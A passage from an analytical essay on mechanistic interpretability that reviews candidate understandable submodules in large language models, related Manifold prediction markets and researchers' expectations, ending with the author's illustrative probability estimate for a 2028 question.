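In the last step, Haiku compares the space left with the length of the next word. It stores these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A rule of this kind, using only three dimensions, ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 per cent of the time.

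Two kinds of intervention support the account. Removing the dimensions that hold the character count made the model's predictions much worse where a new line was due but hardly affected other tokens. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the count with the average activation for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break. Editing the number of remaining characters had a similar effect.

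Many heads contribute to the count. Each one attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. From this it makes a rough estimate by multiplying the number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent. The resulting count is typically off by about five characters.

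These five heads come closer to meeting the isolation condition than anything else in this group of studies. In a standard transformer, the first attention layer reads only the token vectors, so no other component can influence the heads' output. Running them alone should therefore give the same output as running them in the model. A researcher would still need a trained probe to convert that output into a number, and the later steps depend on much more of the network. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length.

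Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on it. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the analysis on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and its results do not fully match the original ones. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. Some otherwise capable models may therefore lack a counter like Haiku's.

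### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers had proposed general-purpose parts of language models well before these studies. The best known is the induction head, which continues repeated text. If a prompt contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", an induction head predicts "Dalloway". This takes two attention heads. The first marks each token with the identity of the one before it, so "Dalloway" is marked as following "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the other head finds the token with that mark and copies it. The procedure is short, and general enough to work for words that never appeared together in the training data.

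In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are a main reason models can learn from examples in a prompt. They gave six lines of evidence, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research. One was that the heads form at the same point in training as this ability sharply improves. The timing is suggestive, but other parts of the model could be changing at that point too.

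An induction head needs the same token to appear twice, but a lookback can connect a question about Carla's cup to a drink because the model has copied the same labels to both places.

In 2024, Todd and colleagues described function vectors, which represent a task instead of a token. If a prompt gives several examples of words with their opposites, certain attention heads produce a vector that stands for "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's activations as it processes a prompt with no examples can make it perform the task. The vector acts as an instruction that the rest of the model carries out, so it could not perform the task alone.

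Later work divided these heads into narrower types. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt distinguished the heads behind function vectors from induction heads, and Feucht and colleagues found induction heads that copy whole concepts instead of single tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues located all of these types in Llama-3.3-70B and tried to use them for filtering. Function-vector heads had a causality of 0.002, concept-induction heads 0.080 and ordinary induction heads 0. Only seven of the 79 filter heads were also function-vector heads, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to count separate parts. Removing the function-vector heads lowered filtering accuracy to 88 per cent, so they seem to contribute something, possibly the format of the answer.

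Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives a reason for caution about such roles. He tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple computations such as arithmetic, comparisons and clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads damaged performance on time problems far more than on other kinds. The heads' activations revealed which kind of problem the model was solving, and restoring one head at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Many studies would consider this enough evidence to call these heads a mechanism for time arithmetic.

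Quirke then moved the leading head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. This made the addition answer about 3.4 times as likely, but moving an activation from another subtraction prompt made that prompt's answer about 3.8 times as likely. The head carried general information about the prompt, not the instruction to add. None of the heads he tested clearly transferred a computation, though he ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The same method did detect function vectors when he added them to prompts that did not specify a task.

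Filter heads pass a test much like the one these heads failed, because moving their queries to another prompt makes the model apply the first prompt's criterion to a new list. The difference may be due to the number of heads. Quirke's sets had at most five, while a single filter head was often too weak to change the answer, so the team had to swap 79 together. A search for a few important heads might miss a computation spread over dozens.

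### Sorting and searching

None of these mechanisms sorts a list, as Luczkow's quicksort example would. Huang and colleagues recovered a complete sorting program, but from a transformer far too small to qualify. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) also studies models that are too small. It examines heads that check whether a token has already appeared in the context, a basic step in many search procedures. Two such heads in GPT-2 small had false-positive rates of at most 4 per cent, even with 180 different tokens in the context. Balogh also found such heads in larger GPT-2 models and in Pythia-160M, but all these models are weaker than OPT-66B.

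### The candidates against the five conditions

If all ten submodules must come from one model, the Llama 70B models have the most candidates. Researchers have found filter heads, induction heads and lookbacks in them, as well as partial groups of neurons for addition, though not all in the same version. The table covers the mechanisms in this section and includes one row on addition for comparison.

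| Candidate | Isolation | Understandable task | Proof of use | Capable enough model | Possible contribution to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter heads | Partial: one head works as a classifier on the model's activations | Yes: selects items by meaning when the question follows the list | Strong: a transferred test selects the predicted item | Yes: Llama-3.3-70B | One |
| Flags on matching items | No: researchers located the stored result, not the part that computes it | Yes: marks matches when the question comes first | Good: the model chooses an item with a planted flag | Yes: Llama-3.3-70B | One, or part of filtering |
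| Lookback | No: researchers located the variables, not a separable set of heads | Yes: retrieves information by matching a pointer to an address | Strong: swaps produce an answer that neither prompt calls for | Yes: up to Llama-3.1-405B | One to three |
| Character counter | Close: five heads need only the token vectors, plus a probe to read the result | Yes: estimates the length of the current line | Strong: changing the count changes the line break | Yes: Claude 3.5 Haiku | One |
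| Boundary heads | Untested | Yes: detect that a line is nearly full | Good: changing the remaining space changes the line break | Yes: Claude 3.5 Haiku | One, or part of line breaking |
| Induction heads | Untested in large models | Yes: continue repeated text | Suggestive: they form as learning from examples improves | Yes: Llama-3.3-70B | One |
| Function vectors | No: other parts carry out the task | Varies with the task | Good: adding the vector starts the task | Yes: Llama-3.3-70B | None, or one per task |
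| Addition | Untested | Yes: adds short numbers | Strong: swaps change sums and months as predicted | Yes: Llama 3.1 8B | One, or up to four with the other operations |

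## Forecasts and what they rest on

Luczkow asks for ten submodules, but nobody has yet extracted even one part of a capable model that clearly meets all his conditions. If his deadline is the start of 2028, researchers have less than fifteen months left. Prediction markets offer numerical forecasts on related questions with few reasons behind them, and researchers who explain their expectations seldom attach a number.

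### Related markets on Manifold

People on Manifold bet a play currency called mana, and the price of a YES share serves as the market's probability. Luczkow's 2028 market has apparently drawn few bets. It is missing from a list of 40 of Luczkow's markets, ranked by amount traded, that goes down to about 6,000 mana. Its price would therefore be weak evidence of what informed people expect.

Far more people have bet on a Manifold market by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and will decide the outcome himself. The bet in *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* is on whether anyone will have decoded something inside a language model whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky mentions a paper in which researchers found where GPT-J stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France and changed it, so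 that the model placed the tower in Rome. This does not count, because early AI programs could store such facts too. An explanation of how a model can talk like a person presumably would count, since no earlier program could do that.

Luczkow's question is easier in this respect, since its examples (addition, decision trees and quicksort) were all familiar long before 2006. When a trader in Yudkowsky's market cited a study of how models link people to their attributes, another replied that old programs did this with expressions like "lives(Alice,Paris)". The lookbacks in Llama would probably fail Yudkowsky's criteria for the same reason, yet they are among the better candidates for Luczkow's 2028 question. Yudkowsky's market could therefore easily resolve NO while Luczkow's resolves YES.

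The probability in Yudkowsky's market fell from 34 per cent, when 776 people had traded, to 26 per cent with 789 traders and 11 per cent with 802. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the probability that something will happen by a deadline tends to drop as the deadline approaches and it still hasn't happened. On Manifold, the trader who had bet the most on YES expected fast progress because few people had seriously tried mechanistic interpretability until recently, and simple ideas such as using autoencoders to find features had tended to work. He also thought that any new algorithm would consist of smaller parts that people could understand. This last argument supports a YES answer to Luczkow's question more directly than to Yudkowsky's, because Luczkow asks only for the smaller parts.

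The Manifold market *Will researchers extract a novel program from the weights of an LLM* comes closer to Luczkow's idea of extraction. It required a technique, by the end of 2025, that could translate an algorithm in the weights of a model with more than 50 billion parameters into a language such as C or Python. The program did not have to be understandable, but it could not just copy out all the weights. Huang and colleagues published their translation of transformers into RASP only in 2026, and it worked on very small models.

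Leo Gao, first author of the study of weight-sparse transformers, has a market on whether researchers will fully understand a model by 2028, a much higher bar than finding ten parts. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* also concerns full understanding, despite the percentage in its title. It resolves YES once researchers broadly agree that they understand GPT-2 completely, and otherwise stays open, so a price of 33 per cent does not mean that researchers have explained a third of GPT-2.

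The only one of these markets with a known result is Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). It used a list of research questions that Neel Nanda published in December 2022. When the market opened in July 2023, 12 of the problems had existing work listed beside them. By the start of 2025, 29 did, or 14.5 per cent, which the market's creator rounded down to 14. The market counted a problem as solved as soon as the list showed some work on it, so the figure could overstate progress. It could also understate progress if nobody kept the list up to date.

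| Question | Deadline | Probability or result | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a pattern unfamiliar in 2006 | End of 2026 | 11% | 802 | 470,000 |
| Extracting a novel program from a large model | End of 2025 | 27% before the deadline | 11 | 148 |
| Understanding GPT-2 completely | None (trading closes in 2055) | 33% | 8 | 425 |
| Share of 200 open problems with listed work | Start of 2025 | Resolved at 14% | 8 | 222 |

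### Why the prices carry little weight

In a market with few traders, a small bet can change the price a lot. The GPT-2 market stood at 36 per cent after six people had traded a total of 325 mana. Two more traders and another 100 mana brought it to 33 per cent. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* reports that bets of about 300 mana (about $3) were enough to cause spikes in another thin market. Even in Yudkowsky's market, one purchase of 3,000 mana raised the price from 32 to 35 per cent.

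In principle, a trader who knows better can profit by correcting a wrong price, but the reward is small when the market resolves far in the future. If such a market gives YES a 10 per cent chance, a trader who is certain of NO pays 0.90 mana for a NO share that will be worth 1 mana if NO is correct. The trader may have to wait years for that gain of about 11 per cent.

Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, so one market with eight traders could be badly wrong even if, across thousands of markets, events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

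A market's creator also has to interpret its terms, and one of Luczkow's other markets shows how he does this. Manifold's *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic be able to generalize* had 98 traders and about 21,000 mana in bets. In January 2026 he resolved it YES after asking Anthropic's Claude Opus to do arithmetic with 100-digit numbers. He could not rule out that Claude had trained extensively on such numbers, but thought it unlikely because such training would waste a great deal of money. Some traders complained. One had said earlier that people were "just betting on what interpretation the creator will accept".

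He therefore accepted an informal test and a plausible argument on a point he couldn't check. But he had rejected a paper that showed the required ability in transformers trained only on narrow tasks, because they were not language models. He didn't object to the paper's altered architecture and called minor modifications normal. This makes it more likely that a capable weight-sparse model would count.

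As of October 2025, he had not said how complex a submodule has to be. A commenter had asked whether a part that does date arithmetic, such as finding the date two weeks after 19 January, would be enough. The neurons that Llama uses to add both numbers and months are close to this example.

### What researchers expect

The most prominent target date comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In April 2025, his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* set the company the goal of making interpretability able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This is a goal, not a forecast, and it differs from Luczkow's. Anthropic could reach Amodei's goal without isolating any algorithms, since a detector that recognised deception from a model's activations would help even if nobody knew what procedure the model followed when it deceived.

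Eric Ho, a founder of Goodfire, goes much further and predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. If he is right, ten submodules should be easy to find. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* bases its case for optimism partly on the circuits and the orderly structure in activations that researchers have already found in language and image models. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. The evidence it cites supports continued progress better than the 2028 date.

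Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, he said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" because what researchers find is complex and messy. The host, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

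Three months later, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that his team had turned from reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems that stand in for the real ones. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

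Nanda doubts that we can understand a whole model well enough to guarantee its behaviour. Finding ten submodules would be a far smaller achievement, so the 2028 question could resolve YES even if he is right. His change of direction probably lowers the odds, though, because a team that starts with prompting has little reason to spend months isolating an adder. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a similar complaint. Interpretability methods need more resources than methods that treat the model as a black box, yet pragmatic researchers compare the two on the same task. They then keep the work that beats the simpler method, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

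In late 2025, Gao defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares it to finding a fault in a program with a debugger, which shows at once which assumptions were wrong, rather than with print statements, which reveal a little on each run. He also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and argues that an alignment method is more likely to keep working on such systems if people know why it works.

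Gao's evidence for progress is that some of his team's circuits need only about six neurons and attention channels for behaviour roughly as complex as the indirect-object task. He acknowledges that the comparison is difficult because his team trained new models to be interpretable. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. One strict test is causal scrubbing, which replaces a model's activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Gao thinks the zero scores are a reason to keep working because they leave so much room for measurable improvement.

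Gao's proposed milestone is an interpretable GPT-1, a model on the scale of OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018. Success would be a major advance but would not meet Luczkow's fourth condition, because GPT-1 is much weaker than OPT-66B. Gao expects studying it to teach researchers how to produce an interpretable GPT-2, so his main route to larger models has several steps and is unlikely to reach them by 2028. His other suggestion, to use bridges to explain a narrow slice of an existing model, could work sooner. Even tiny models can be hard to explain. In January 2026, researchers introduced AlgZoo, a set of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remained uninterpreted.

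One reader objected to Gao that no person could hold all the detail in a large AI system. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader conceded that heuristic arguments might replace proof, but said that self-repair makes them difficult in practice. This is a serious objection to finding one submodule and proving that no others exist, but a weaker one to finding ten, because a successful edit to a submodule that does addition is evidence about that submodule whatever else the model contains.

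Another reader, a mathematician, wondered whether each small region of the data might have its own valid explanation, with no single explanation that holds everywhere. Llama filters a list in one of two ways, depending on whether the question comes before or after the list, which partly fits this idea.

Other sceptics doubt that a short explanation exists. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a much simpler model that behaved the same way. A short account would leave out unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contained a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

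That argument is persuasive about whole models, but Hinton's example doesn't rule out simple submodules inside them. An enormous program can still contain a ten-line sorting function. Addition, for instance, has simple rules that people have known for centuries. The argument does apply to a submodule if the model adds using a large collection of rules with many exceptions, because "adds two numbers" would then leave out most of the mechanism.

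Sceptics also say that interpretability has contributed little to AI progress. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. If he is right, developers have a practical reason to look for understandable parts, and more of them might do so.

### Whether AI systems could speed up the search

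These forecasts mostly assume that people do the work. AI systems could do much of it by 2028. Luczkow's terms don't exclude this, and Gao has confirmed that his market can resolve YES if AI assistants did a lot of the work. One reader told Gao that basically every path to YES he could imagine would depend heavily on them. Another defender of ambitious research lists automation as a reason it could succeed in time, and considers an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a large amount of AI labour.

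The search for circuits is already automated, so automating the explanation of what each component does could save the most effort. Language models have begun to write these explanations. In the study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the results depended heavily on which language model wrote the descriptions. Some of what looks uninterpretable in a network may therefore reflect the limits of the model describing it, and better models could raise the success rate without any new theory.

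Finding ten submodules would also suit an AI agent, because software can check much of the result. The agent could propose a set of neurons and heads, run them alone on thousands of inputs, edit them, and measure whether the full model's answers changed as predicted. It could repeat this far more often than a person.

An agent searching for submodules may find parts that pass its test but don't reflect how the model works. Drori's pruning, which involved no intelligent agent, assembled a circuit for a task that the model had no reason to learn, and an agent with more freedom would have more ways to make the same mistake. Its findings would need checks that it had not optimised against, such as new kinds of prompt and adversarial removals. People would still have to decide whether two overlapping sets of neurons were one submodule or two.

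Automation would help most if labour has been the field's main constraint. Gao and colleagues needed about a day to understand each of their simple circuits, so ten would take one person about two weeks. Understanding such circuits in small sparse models therefore already takes little labour. Researchers disagree about what to look for in large ordinary models, and faster searching alone won't resolve that disagreement.

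### An illustrative forecast

A forecast for the 2028 question depends on how strictly Luczkow reads his conditions. The probabilities in this subsection are the author's own judgements, meant to show which conditions matter most.

On the strict reading, a part must do its job with the rest of the model removed, given only the inputs it would normally receive. Researchers must also edit its procedure, for example by making it sort in reverse order, and all ten parts must come from one model. On the lenient reading, the other components can stay at fixed average values, swapping a part's result for another is enough to prove that the model uses it, and findings from different teams and models can be counted together.

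Each number in the table is the chance that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold. The first four rows together give the chance that at least one part will qualify before 2028, and the fifth gives the chance that ten will qualify if one does.

| Condition | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| A capable enough model | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| An understandable task | 0.97 | 0.99 |
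| Proof of use | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Isolation | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ten submodules | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| All five | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The first two conditions are close to certain because researchers already study capable models and choose tasks that people understand. Proof of use is less certain on the strict reading, since most experiments on large models have changed a value rather than a procedure. Isolation gets an even chance because a few candidates, such as the heads that count characters in Haiku and the 28 neurons that add in Llama, look small enough for someone to test separately from the rest of the model within fifteen months.

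The count of ten has the lowest probability on both readings. A strict count of the candidates gives about five: filter heads, lookbacks, the character counter, induction heads and an adder. A generous count reaches twelve by adding the flags on matching items and the boundary heads, and by counting three lookbacks and four arithmetic operations separately. The candidates come from several models, and none has yet clearly passed a test of isolation.

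The forecast depends heavily on whether the candidates pass or fail together. Suppose each of the twelve has an even chance of passing. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least ten pass is 79 in 4,096, or about 2 per cent. If one method would isolate all of them or none, that probability is 50 per cent. The real situation is probably between these two cases, because a method that extracts an adder from an MLP layer may not help with attention heads that filter a list.

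Luczkow said that a badly tangled result would most likely mean NO, which suggests a strict reading, but he resolved his arithmetic market on fairly relaxed evidence. Giving the strict reading a weight of 70 per cent and the lenient one 30 per cent, the total is

$$0.7 \times 0.016 + 0.3 \times 0.261 \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 per cent. If isolation were certain and everything else stayed the same, this would rise only to 12 per cent. If the count of ten were certain, it would rise to 45 per cent.

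The total also depends on the choice of reading. Weighting the strict and lenient readings equally would raise it to 14 per cent. If Luczkow meant the end of 2028, the extra year of research would raise it to about 13 per cent, assuming that year increased the chance of reaching ten to 0.10 on the strict reading and 0.50 on the lenient one.
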